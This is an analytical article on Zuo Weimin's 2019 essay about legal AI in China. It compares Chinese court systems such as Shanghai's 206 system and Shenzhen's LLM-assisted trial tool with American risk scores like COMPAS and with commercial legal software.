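# Zuo Weimin's "Hot and Cold": A 2019 Essay on Legal AI in China

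## The essay and the enthusiasm it questioned

Legal AI is software that does or supports legal work, such as finding earlier cases, checking evidence, reviewing contracts or predicting rulings. Chinese courts adopted it in the mid-2010s as part of a national programme to build "smart courts". Zuo Weimin's *热与冷* (2019), whose full title translates as "Hot and Cold: Rethinking Chinese Legal AI", critically assesses that effort. The twelve-page essay appeared in the second 2019 issue of the Chinese journal Global Law Review. Zuo argued that talk about legal AI among Chinese officials and academics far exceeded its benefit to judges, while in the United States the government did less and the results were better.

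Zuo came to "Hot and Cold" as a specialist in criminal procedure who also did empirical legal research, which uses data and statistics to study how law works in practice rather than to interpret legal texts. According to Sichuan University Law School's *Zuo weimin* (2010), he joined the university in 1988, became a full professor in 1994 and took his doctorate in 1999, with visiting posts at Yale, Columbia and Harvard. His earlier study *从引证看中国刑事诉讼法学研究* counted the citations in every criminal procedure article that one leading law journal printed between 1985 and 2009, and found that authors seldom cited each other to disagree, and did so less and less. In *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, Zuo and Wang welcomed online court judgments as research material but criticized flawed data and immature technical methods.

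The smart court is a broader idea than legal AI. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, traces the programme to a five-year plan that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2013. The court is China's highest and also directs the administration and technology of lower courts. The first steps were public websites, including China Judgments Online, where courts post their decisions. The term "smart court" entered the top court's annual report in 2016, and a 2017 directive defined it as a court that handles all its business online, discloses the whole process as the law requires and offers "all-round intelligent services". Much of this is digitisation, which doesn't require AI.

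### The thesis

Zuo uses "hot" and "cold" to mean strong and weak activity. He applies the words to talk, meaning government policy and scholarship, and to practice, meaning working tools.

| | China | Abroad, chiefly the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Hot: "虚热", false heat | Cold: governments are more cautious (Zuo gives this no label) |
| Practice | Cold: "真冷", real cold | Hot: "实热", real heat |

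Zuo hedges his two verdicts on China slightly, calling the heat "often" false and the cold "basically" real. By real heat he means relatively successful use. His boldest claim, about the top left cell, is that no other country had backed the large-scale use of AI in justice and public security from the top as China had. He does not review other countries' policies to support this.

Lucero (2019) made a charge similar to Zuo's claim of false heat, judging in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* that China's AI ambitions had so far served rhetorical and political goals more than substantive ones. Lucero was the harsher critic. Zuo thought that the talk ran ahead of practice and that practice should catch up, while Lucero thought the talk itself did damage by making it harder for institutions to share information and settle who does what.

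### Official enthusiasm

The top court's interest in AI predates the documents that Zuo lists. It held a seminar on the subject on 25 February 2016, according to China Daily's *Top court holds informatization seminar* (2016). Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, lectured on the latest applications, and Zhou Qiang, the court's president, spoke of building smart courts.

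Zuo writes that in November of that year, Zhou told a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that he would actively promote AI in the judicial field. China Daily's *SPC heads talks on smart court construction* (2016) quoted Zhou at the same forum on what information technology could do for the fairness, quality and efficiency of judgments.

Two national documents followed in 2017. Premier Li Keqiang's government work report of 5 March named AI in a list of technologies to develop, between new materials and integrated circuits. Zuo took this as a clear signal to the world that China would be a pioneer of AI, though the sentence he quotes is about industry and does not mention courts. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its development plan for a new generation of AI. (China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*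 (2017) dates it to 8 July; Zuo's date of 20 July is apparently the day the government put it online.)

Zuo quotes the plan's general aim, a first-mover advantage in AI, but not its short paragraph on smart courts, which would have helped his case most. In that paragraph, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wanted one data platform for trials, personnel, disclosure and monitoring, and AI for collecting evidence, analysing cases and reading legal documents. Zuo also doesn't mention the top court's own 2017 directive on smart courts, which would have strengthened his case too. Papagianneas considers the directive by far the most important document of the programme, chiefly for its full definition of a smart court. It also signalled to every court in the country that the phase of local pilots was over.

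As local evidence, Zuo cites a cooperation agreement on "AI + courts" that iFlytek signed in 2018 with the high courts of Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. He also cites the 206 system, which Shanghai's high court developed to assist in criminal cases, mainly by checking evidence against set standards.

Cui (2017), *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, illustrates the enthusiasm of the time. Cui Yadong was president of the Shanghai court, which Party leaders gave the task of developing an AI system on 6 February 2017. A trial run began on 3 May, and by the end of June the system's database held 16.95 million items and work had begun on evidence guidelines for 18 offences. On 10 July the court demonstrated the system at a national meeting on judicial reform, to high praise. Cui also expected AI to reduce favouritism, since software has no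 material desires or feelings. Zuo was much less impressed with the system's performance.

Zuo treats companies mainly as the courts' partners and hardly asks what they stood to gain, a question that deserves more attention. iFlytek's chairman gave a lecture to the top court nine months before Zhou's pledge in Wuzhen, and his company then helped build the 206 system and signed up four high courts. Suppliers probably helped create the enthusiasm they were serving. Papagianneas reports a related objection, that the disputes handled by Zhejiang's online court system arose on the shopping sites of Alibaba, the e-commerce company that supplied the system with data and cloud services.

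Officials have remained enthusiastic about AI since the essay appeared. In 2025 the State Council called for faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society up to 2035. That November, *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, presented AI case-handling tools and internet courts as parts of a modern judicial system.

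### The rush of papers

To measure academic interest, Zuo searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of journal articles, for the keywords "law" and "artificial intelligence". Before 2016 he found 10 to 15 items a year, and in many years fewer than ten. He found 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017. Books and conferences multiplied too, and legal AI began to appear among the topics of major national research grants. Zuo had reviewed projects for the Ministry of Science and Technology. Many of the bids were for digitising trials, and the amounts of money involved startled him.

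Some of these authors asked how AI would affect the legal system as a whole, including whether code might replace law. Others debated whether an AI could be a legal person. A third group wrote about individual branches of law, with articles on property crime in the age of AI, AI as an independent company director, and criminal penalties for intelligent robots. One scholar in this group proposed three such penalties: deleting the robot's data, modifying its program, and destroying it permanently.

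The jump from 15 to 288 is too steep to be an accident of the search, but it is weaker evidence about legal AI than it looks. The two keywords catch articles on the law of AI as well as articles on AI for lawyers, and nearly all the topics Zuo lists belong to the law of AI. An article about punishing robots does not exaggerate what a court's search tool can do. Part of the contrast between hot talk and cold practice therefore comes from comparing two different subjects. Zuo partly concedes this when he complains that his colleagues mostly discuss how to regulate AI and seldom look at how it works. He also ran no matching search of foreign journals, so his figures show that Chinese interest rose, but not whether it was greater than interest elsewhere.

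Others also criticized the boom, including Liu Yanhong (2019), who called much of it an academic bubble in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*. The boom continued anyway. In *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, Sun Jianwei (2026) ranks digital law, the wider field that has grown up around these questions, among the fastest-growing branches of legal study in China. Sun notes that critics still call the field anti-intellectual and hypothetical.

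### Why China was keener

Zuo attributes the difference in talk to attitudes. People in the West, he writes, have worried about machines since the first computers, and AlphaGo's victories at Go spread the worry further. They associate AI with villains in films like The Terminator. They also guard their rights closely, so their governments restrict what anyone may do with data. Many Chinese people, by contrast, see AI as a tool that serves them and are optimistic about its drawbacks. The Chinese state sees it as a way to overtake the West. Chinese law also makes entry easy and imposes few limits, so even regulators' slowness becomes an advantage.

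The aim of catching up has the best support of these reasons, since the State Council's plan states it explicitly. The claim about fear is much weaker. Zuo supports it with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might become a real threat to humanity, Elon Musk's warning that it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that robots may one day keep humans like livestock. He cites no survey of opinion in either the West or China. At least some Chinese scholars were also alarmed. Zuo takes Musk's remark from a 2017 Chinese journal article whose title describes AI as a technological fire that threatens human civilisation.

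Zuo's main example of the legal limits is an American ruling. In June 2018 the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, restricts police access to long-term records of where a person's phone has been. The ruling does limit the use of data, but it concerned the police rather than software in courtrooms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which he mentions later, is more relevant. He writes that it restricts the use of data considerably and has to some extent hindered the online publication of court records.

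The explanation also fits poorly with the rest of the thesis. If fear and a strong sense of rights held the West back, they should have held back its courts too, but Zuo mainly claims that American courts were ahead. He answers that Western governments stayed cautious in national planning while practical use kept expanding. That may be true of the United States, but the states run most of the courts there, which alone could explain the lack of a national plan for court AI, regardless of how the public felt about robots.

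If the two publics did differ in 2019, the difference has probably shrunk. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article on Chinese AI legislation, describes how growing worries about discrimination, privacy, jobs and loss of control are turning into "a new public anxiety". It argues that lawmakers should not be led by that mood. It also mentions that China is going to draft an AI law, so the light rules that Zuo counted as an advantage may not last either.

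### Ji Weidong's opposite worry

Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used the same metaphor for a different complaint. His "cold thoughts on judicial AI fever" appear in *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (Ji, 2021). Shuai Yinan dates the Chinese original to the first 2018 issue of the journal 东方法学, about a year before Zuo's essay.

Ji doesn't object to software that saves judges some searching, but he fears software that drafts the judgment. The judge would formally remain in charge and review the draft, but judges have too many cases and fixed deadlines, so Ji expects them to rely on it eventually. The judge and the company that processes the data would then decide the case together, and it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. The data would also entrench errors from old judgments. Arguing in court would lose its purpose, and so would appealing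 if the same software was used for both decisions.

Ji cited an early example, the Zichuan District Court in Shandong, which used a computer program to help set criminal sentences in the 2000s. The court's president defended the program, saying that judges in rural, mountainous areas had little professional training and often abused their discretion. Ji thought the effort deserved credit for that reason, but still wanted judges to keep their discretion.

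Zuo complained that the tools did not work, while Ji worried about how effective tools would affect judicial power. Yang Yanchao, in *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析*, sorts Chinese scholars into supporters and opponents of AI in judging. Ji leans towards the opponents. Zuo fits neither camp, since he wanted more legal AI but thought poorly of what the courts had. He gives little attention to the danger Ji saw. He calls the algorithm in an American study fairer and more objective than prosecutors' judgement, whereas Ji expects algorithms to inherit, and sometimes magnify, the prejudices of past practice.

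Zuo and Ji could both be right about the same tool, since a judge short of time may rely on a search result that is wrong. Ji's fear is mostly hypothetical as long as judges ignore the tools. It becomes urgent once the tools are good enough for judges to trust, and Zuo was asking for tools of that quality.

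## What the systems delivered in Chinese courts

Zuo's evidence for "real cold" fills little more than a paragraph of the essay. He discusses a similar-case system in one city, Jiangsu's "smart trial" system and Shanghai's 206 system, with the most detail on the first. A similar-case system finds earlier judgments that resemble the case before a judge, so that courts decide similar cases the same way.

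### How a similar-case search goes wrong

Shuai described in 2020 how such a system works. Developers collect past judgments and label the main elements in some of them, which in a criminal case include the offender, the act and its target. A neural network learns from these examples to pick out the same elements in a new case's documents, such as an arrest approval or a search record. The system then compares those elements with its database, so the judge doesn't have to think of search terms. It sends the judge the closest cases, along with the relevant statutes and judicial interpretations.

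Zuo asked judges in "City C, Province S" about the system their courts provided. (The initials fit Chengdu in Sichuan, where he teaches.) Some said the system couldn't find precise matches, and that its cases came only from provinces such as Henan and Shandong and were concentrated in certain years, with none from others.

The gaps in place and time arise when developers assemble the collection. Better matching can't repair them, because the system can't rank a judgment it doesn't hold. They are also easy to miss, since a list of ten Henan judgments looks as complete as a list from the whole country. A judge in Province S mainly needs to know how the higher courts there will view the case, and Henan judgments are a poor guide to that where regional practice differs. Missing years can hide a change in the law or in sentencing policy.

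Imprecise matches arise later, when the system reads the new case and compares it with the old ones. Shuai gives examples of problems at both steps. Software easily recognises the phrase "voluntarily surrendered", which matters for sentencing, but may miss the same fact when the file says that a suspect ran to the police station after his sister scolded him. The comparison can also be too crude. "Home robbery" covers both people who entered a house to rob it and people who entered to steal and then turned violent. A system that can't tell them apart sends the judge a set of judgments that have little in common except a clause of the Criminal Law.

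Such a system can also hide disagreement. Chinese courts once differed over whether taking virtual property was theft or a computer crime. Shuai points out that if the prosecutor had charged theft, the judge would see only the theft cases and might never learn that other courts had treated it as a computer crime.

The Supreme People's Court later set a standard for such searches. Guidance that took effect in July 2020 requires a similar case to resemble the pending one in its basic facts, disputed points and legal questions, according to a note that year by the lawyers Wang Yan and Sun Muran for the firm Han Kun. Two home robberies that have only a clause in common would not meet that standard.

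Zuo writes that many judges ended up using companies' search platforms on the public internet. He rightly offers this as proof that the official system didn't work, but it also shows that judges wanted such a tool and that Chinese companies could supply a more useful one. The failure was therefore in the courts' own system more than in Chinese legal AI in general.

Zuo doesn't say how many judges he spoke to, in how many courts, or which product they used. He reports no usage figures and didn't test the system himself. For the interviews he cites his own 2018 article on how AI can produce similar judgments in similar cases, so the complaints were probably about a year old when "Hot and Cold" appeared. They are still believable as complaints about one system, because anyone with access could check whether the results came only from Henan and Shandong, and the judges had no obvious reason to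 invent this. But they don't show how well such systems worked in courts across China.

### Jiangsu and Shanghai

The essay's evidence from Jiangsu is one sentence reporting that some judges in the province's basic-level courts said they hadn't used the system. Zuo doesn't say why. They may have found it useless, had no training, or worked in courts that didn't have it yet.

Zuo's account of the 206 system relies on an article that Liu Pinxin published in a prosecutors' journal in 2017. Liu wrote that the system mainly checked whether evidence was lawful in form and still faced "some obstacles" in reviewing its substance. Checking form might involve confirming that a record is signed and dated, while reviewing substance means judging whether the evidence is true and proves the charge. Liu was judging a system in its first year, and Zuo repeated the judgement in 2019 without updating it.

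By then the system had grown to include evidence standards for 71 common offences, according to Shuai. The software checked individual items of evidence and whether the links between them formed a complete chain. People still had to check some material, such as handwriting. In January 2019 a Shanghai court used the system at a robbery and murder trial, where it transcribed speech and put evidence on screen when the judge or lawyers asked for it.

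Much of this account comes from a book by Cui Yadong, whose court built the system, so it covers what the software was meant to do more than how well it worked. Shuai also reaches a conclusion close to Liu's. When a party offers a new kind of evidence, such as a record stored on a blockchain, the court must first decide what would make it reliable, and it can't do that with preset standards.

Zuo goes further and writes that China had basically no tools in use that could predict judgments, which looks wrong. The 206 system included a sentencing model that learned from 300,000 theft cases. Shuai also describes software that warned judges when their decision differed markedly from 85% of similar judgments by their own court and those above it. If the judge persisted, the software sent the decision to the head of the division for discussion. These examples don't show that the predictions were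 good.

The warnings also make usage figures harder to interpret. Shuai expects judges to follow such a system because resisting it means extra work and scrutiny. A court could therefore report heavy use of a tool that its judges thought poor. Judges in City C, meanwhile, could want a similar-case search but avoid the one they had.

### What later researchers found

Research since 2019 has mostly supported Zuo on the older tools, though it has added few measurements. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, studied how court technology affects the public's view of justice by surveying roughly 1,000 internet users and interviewing more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They did not set out to assess how well the technology worked for judges.

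In a later interview, Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, Benjamin Chen said that judges' feedback had generally not been very positive. Judges said the search algorithms found cases that were similar, but not close enough to help. Chen and his fellow researcher Li had run into the same difficulty while building their own similar-case search, which could easily sort cases into broad types but struggled to find a truly similar one. Chen thought the success of AI in Chinese courts was "a little overblown", and he doubted official reports that technology had halved the time it took to resolve cases.

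This matches the first complaint from City C, and the researchers' own attempt suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one badly made product. But Chen gave no numbers either.

Chen and Li also covered tools that Zuo left out because he focused on judges. More than 100 courts had installed Xiao Fa, a robot that explains legal terms to visitors in a child's voice. Its maker also ran an advice service on the messaging app WeChat that reportedly received 30,000 requests a day. Machines in court lobbies estimated a visitor's chance of winning and the costs of going to court, which could nudge people towards mediation. The legal-aid seekers liked filing complaints and following their cases online, though that is digitisation more than AI. Most of them would believe a human expert over a machine if the two disagreed.

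Official statistics suggest that almost all Chinese courts had adopted such tools by 2023. According to a report on court technology from that year, cited in *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026), over 97% of Chinese courts had systems that automatically suggest cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% had sentencing tools. These figures count courts that have a tool, not judges who find it useful. City C would have counted towards the 97%. The generative AI figure is especially weak evidence of regular use, since ChatGPT had only appeared in late 2022.

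Sprick also describes LawBench, which tests AI models on Chinese law. The models did remarkably well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it. This weakness differs from the one Zuo's judges described and is more serious for software that drafts judgments. Models have improved quickly, so such scores soon go out of date. The Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal model, Faxin, in November 2024, but Sprick found no LawBench results for it.

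### The Shenzhen system

Shenzhen's courts provide the best evidence that the "cold" in Zuo's title has ended, at least in one city. In 2023 the city's intermediate court began working with an AI company on a system that uses a large language model, which is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write. According to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), the court assigned 11 judges to the project full time to make sure the software suited their colleagues' daily work. The system went live for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024 and was later extended to administrative and criminal cases.

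The court published a white paper on the system in September 2026. *从辅助办案到数智原生* (Wu Lingshan, 2026) reports the white paper's figures, most of which run to 31 August.

| Stage | What the system does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Checks applications to open a case | Over 1.3 million applications |
| Reading the file | Extracts parties, dates, amounts and evidence, and builds an index | 609,000 cases |
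| Hearing | Identifies the disputed issues and drafts an outline with questions to ask | 269,000 hearings |
| Judgment | Drafts the document once the judge has decided | 678,000 documents |
| Legal research | Finds statutes, interpretations and reference cases | 22.7 million uses |

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a three-step pattern at the drafting stage. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. They expect the pattern to last however good the models become, because the judge remains responsible for the result.

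The system may have succeeded partly because its job is easier than the one City C's software failed at. John Zhuang Liu, a co-author of the study, told 第一财经 that the reasoning in a Chinese judgment can't cite earlier cases, so the model mainly has to find the right statutes. It looks these up in an official legal database before it writes, and many judges told him that it hardly ever invents them. The system also searches for reference cases, but a poor match does less harm than it would in a tool built only to find similar cases.

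Liu interviewed about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has kept in touch with them since. Many judges resisted the system at first, but most began to use it often after trying it. An experienced judge of company cases valued it because it retained every detail, while he could miss one even if he took notes on everything. Judges who handled small loans saw little point in it, because their cases need hardly any reasoning. One judge thought it unhelpful for both very simple and very complex cases, though some company-law judges disagreed about the complex ones.

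These interviews contradict Zuo's picture more directly than any usage figure does, since he too relied on what judges said. The account of them also gives a date and an approximate number, and includes dissenting views. But 20 people are a small group, and some of them built the system. Liu isn't a detached observer either, as he is deputy director of a Ministry of Justice laboratory and considers the use of AI in courts low-risk and high-benefit.

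His one serious worry is that a model that always produces well-organised arguments for the judge's first view may reinforce a mistake the judge would have noticed when writing the reasons without help. Liu and Li tested this idea in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence.

### Use, output and quality

In June 2026 第一财经 reported that the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, and by the end of August the figure was over 700,000. Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025 alone, so the system has probably assisted in at least two-fifths of their cases since its launch. That is far more use than Zuo reported in Jiangsu. But these totals measure use, and a case can be counted whether the judge kept the draft, rewrote it or discarded it.

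Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That was 261 more than the average in Guangdong province, according to Zheng (2026), *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The white paper adds that organising a case file, which could take a whole day, now takes tens of minutes in some situations. It credits the AI only in part, because the courts also changed how they managed trials, set up more specialised procedures and worked on staff motivation. Without a comparison between similar judges with and without the system, nobody can say how much of the 50% rise came from the software.

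Appeals fell by 48%, and judgments that a higher court changed or sent back fell by 65%. These figures are the closest thing to a measure of quality. They are impressive if the mix of cases stayed much the same, but a larger share of simple cases would also lower both rates. Ji Weidong's worry about appeals applies here, since Shenzhen's district courts and the intermediate court above them use the same system. Fewer reversals could mean that judgments have improved, or that both levels of court now make the same mistakes.

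The workload also casts doubt on Shenzhen's safeguard, which is that the judge checks and revises what the model writes. At 744 cases a year, a judge closes about three every working day, which leaves little time for checking, though many of the cases are routine. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, argue that accuracy and time saved are not enough to judge such a system. They would also ask whether it weakens independent judgement or overlooks what is particular to a case, and whether people can find and correct its errors. Shenzhen's published totals don't cover any of this, and a record of how much judges change the drafts would be a good start.

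### The top court's pilots and draft opinion

The Supreme People's Court set the basic limits in its December 2022 opinion on AI in the judicial field, before Shenzhen began. Under the opinion, AI may not replace judges, however far the technology advances. Courts may use its output only for reference, and the judge is responsible for the decision. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the point in his annual report of 9 March 2026. He called for steady and prudent development of AI-assisted trial systems, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

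The court has built functions of the Shenzhen system into the national platform judges use to handle cases. 第一现场's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported a pilot at 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces, with more courts to be added before a gradual national rollout. It described the results as very good but gave no figures from the pilot courts.

Shenzhen's results may not carry over to other courts. Liu notes that some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads, so they need the system less, and that some still lack the digital files it depends on. For these courts, the system may not be worth the cost of its computing power. Low public trust is another obstacle. In a 2025 survey cited by 第一财经, fewer than one in five Chinese internet users were willing to trust large language models in the justice system.

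In November 2026 the Supreme People's Court consulted outsiders on a new opinion, this time specifically on AI-assisted adjudication. Its account, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), published on 20 November, describes two meetings that Zhang Jun chaired, with legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials from central ministries. Zuo was among the scholars who spoke, but the account quotes many remarks without naming the speakers, so what he said is unknown.

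Some speakers wanted more advice from front-line judges and more AI specialists on the development team. One official proposed ethical tests before a system goes live, monitoring while it runs, and an objective evaluation afterwards. Others asked for a separate chapter on prohibited uses and a clear distinction between generative AI and older data tools.

The participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must put the quality of justice before efficiency, run thorough pilots, and never push ahead blindly to create a stir or be first. The last point, which appears in the top court's own account of a meeting on its policy, is close to Zuo's 2019 complaint. It is in some tension with the publicity for Shenzhen's system, which presents it as the first of its kind in the world.

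## The comparison with the United States

Zuo devotes about two pages of the essay to foreign results, far more than to Chinese ones. His examples are tools that American courts used, studies in which researchers ran software on old court records, and commercial products for lawyers. Only the court tools are direct counterparts of the systems he faulted in Jiangsu and Shanghai.

### Risk scores in court

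All the court tools are risk assessment tools, which score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Zuo writes, correctly, that courts in some states had begun using them on a considerable scale in bail and parole decisions, but the idea is much older than the AI boom. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in May 2017, dates the first statistical scoring of released offenders to 1923. Courts began using such scores in sentencing much later. By 2017 the scores were "increasingly commonplace" in the background reports that judges receive before sentencing, according to *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review.

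Zuo's main example is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) described how it works in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Staff enter information from the offender's criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which showed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The program weights the answers, compares the person with a national sample, and gives separate scores from one to ten for the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, so neither the defendant nor the judge can recalculate a score.

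A score describes a group of people with similar records and can't show what one of them will do. Wisconsin's corrections department gave the example of someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has broken the terms of supervision. That person will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

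### The Loomis case

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

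Zuo describes Loomis's complaint as being about objectivity and neutrality. Loomis actually claimed that the score had violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, he was judged as a member of a group, and the score took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers and argue against the scores, and that a score used alongside other evidence didn't stop the judge from treating him as an individual. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that left out gender would give inaccurate scores for both.

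The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that the score rests on group data, that some studies suggest racial bias, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that it wasn't developed for sentencing.

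These warnings reflected mixed evidence. A New York study found COMPAS's predictions satisfactory. Reviewers in California declined to recommend the tool in 2007, but a second Californian study in 2010 found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. In Florida, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed.

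The Loomis ruling is weak evidence for what Zuo calls real heat. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score, and the state's highest court agreed that he had given it "little or no weight". This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the judge named the risk tools when he ruled out probation. Zuo also writes that some states used a risk tool to set the length of sentences, but Wisconsin's highest court had prohibited this, and Indiana's had taken a similar position in 2010.

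The case also complicates Zuo's description of American officials as lukewarm. In 2007, the states' chief justices endorsed sentencing practices based on research, and the American Bar Association urged states to adopt risk tools. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012. Several legislatures, including Kentucky's, passed laws requiring that judges receive risk assessments at sentencing. Zuo was looking for a national plan, but most of the support came from the states and the legal profession.

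Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its view in March 2017 and on 26 June refused to hear the case. No reasons are given in the docket. Zuo suggests, in what he says is a guess, that the nine justices may have refused partly because they were unsure whether and how far courts could use AI.

The government's advice suggests more ordinary reasons for the refusal. The Department of Justice thought the questions were important but that the case was a poor one for settling them. The Wisconsin court had approved only narrow uses, Loomis would probably have received the same sentence anyway, and nobody had established how COMPAS handled gender. Only one other state's highest court had ruled on such tools at sentencing, and it had reached much the same conclusion. The department also wanted lower courts to gain more experience first, which is fairly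 close to Zuo's guess. But the justices didn't have to follow this advice, and a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on whether the lower court was right.

### Studies of past decisions

The essay's most impressive numbers come from research. Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University and colleagues tested whether a machine-learning model could decide better than judges which defendants to release on bail. This is hard to test because past records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. The researchers therefore used differences in how strict judges were. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the model choose the riskiest of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compared the resulting crime rates.

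Zuo reports that such a model could cut the number of people in jail by 25% without increasing crime, or cut crime by 20% with the same number in jail. He adds that this would have the same effect as adding more than 20,000 police officers. His percentages are rounded from the study's results for a national sample of about 150,000 felony defendants. The study's main results, from New York City, were larger, at up to 42% fewer people in jail or 25% less crime, so he understated the evidence here. He also describes the decisions as being about bail or parole, but the study dealt only with bail.

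But these results are simulated. No judge saw the model's predictions, and the calculation assumes that the model makes the decision alone. A real judge could ignore the predictions, and might do so in the cases where they were right.

The New Orleans study is further from practice, and Zuo describes it less accurately. *Algorithms as Prosecutors* (Amaranto, Ash and colleagues, 2017) used records of 280,000 cases and 145,000 defendants from 1988 to 1999, though Zuo gives the end year as 1998. Its model predicted whether people would be rearrested after prosecutors dropped the charges against them. Zuo wrongly writes that it analysed which people would get bail or a reduced sentence. The model was correct about three-quarters of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler model using only age and the severity of the charge. If prosecutors had charged the same share of people but followed the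 model's ranking, the rearrest rate would have been 5% to 9% lower.

The paper gives some support to Zuo's view that the algorithm was fairer than the prosecutors. Among people whose charges prosecutors dropped, 75% of white defendants but only 42% of black defendants were rearrested within five years, which suggests that prosecutors may have been too lenient with white suspects. However, Amaranto and colleagues wrote that biases in their own model needed attention. They acknowledged that prosecutors might drop a charge because they expected to lose at trial, in which case a later arrest doesn't prove the decision wrong. They hadn't yet run the model on the data they had set aside for a final test, and they thought extensive further research was needed before anyone could use it.

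The remaining studies are about predicting US Supreme Court decisions. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman built a model that predicted the court's decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each one. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of about 240,000 individual votes. Zuo gives these figures correctly and compares them with 66% for legal scholars. He does not mention that over the last century of the data, the model beat a simple baseline rule by only about 5%. He also cites researchers at Virginia Tech, who combined the wording of past opinions with the justices' votes and reached 79.46%.

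Such forecasts could help a lawyer decide whether to appeal, but they do little for judges such as the Supreme Court justices, who do not need a program to predict their own votes.

### LawGeex and ROSS

Zuo's best-known commercial example is a contest in which software from the contract-review company LawGeex and 20 experienced lawyers had four hours to find the legal issues in five confidentiality agreements. Relying on an article in the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, Zuo wrote that the software was 95% accurate and took 26 seconds, while the lawyers averaged 85% and took 92 minutes. LawGeex's own report gave the software's accuracy as 94%, a trivial difference. More importantly, LawGeex was testing its own product, and it used short agreements that tend to follow a standard pattern.

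ROSS was a legal research tool built on IBM's Watson system. A lawyer could ask it in ordinary language whether, for example, a company can keep trading after bankruptcy. By April 2016 it had more than 20 clients, including major international law firms. Zuo believed that Western legal AI had entered a virtuous circle of commercial growth, but ROSS closed in early 2021, less than two years after his essay appeared. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival research service Westlaw, had sued it for copying Westlaw material, and ROSS could not afford to keep operating during the case. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected its main defence, fair use, and ROSS appealed. The client list from 2016 was weak evidence of lasting success, though the lawsuit doesn't show that the product was bad.

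These examples are also less American than Zuo's thesis requires. LawGeex, which he calls American, was an Israeli company, and ROSS began in Canada. His other commercial example is Berwin Leighton Paisner, a London law firm that used software to extract ownership details from official property records.

### Different measures of success

Zuo judged Chinese systems by whether judges found them useful in daily work, but most of the foreign ones by how well they performed in a simulation or a company's demonstration. He is open about this, writing that use in the judicial process abroad, "including research", was clearly more solid than in China. But counting research as use largely guarantees that conclusion. By the same standard, the 206 system's sentencing model would have counted as a success for China too.

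The commercial examples have the same problem. A London firm's faster checks of property records are not evidence about courts. China also had private legal software, including the search platforms that judges in City C used. Comparing private products in both countries, or court systems in both, might have shown a much smaller gap.

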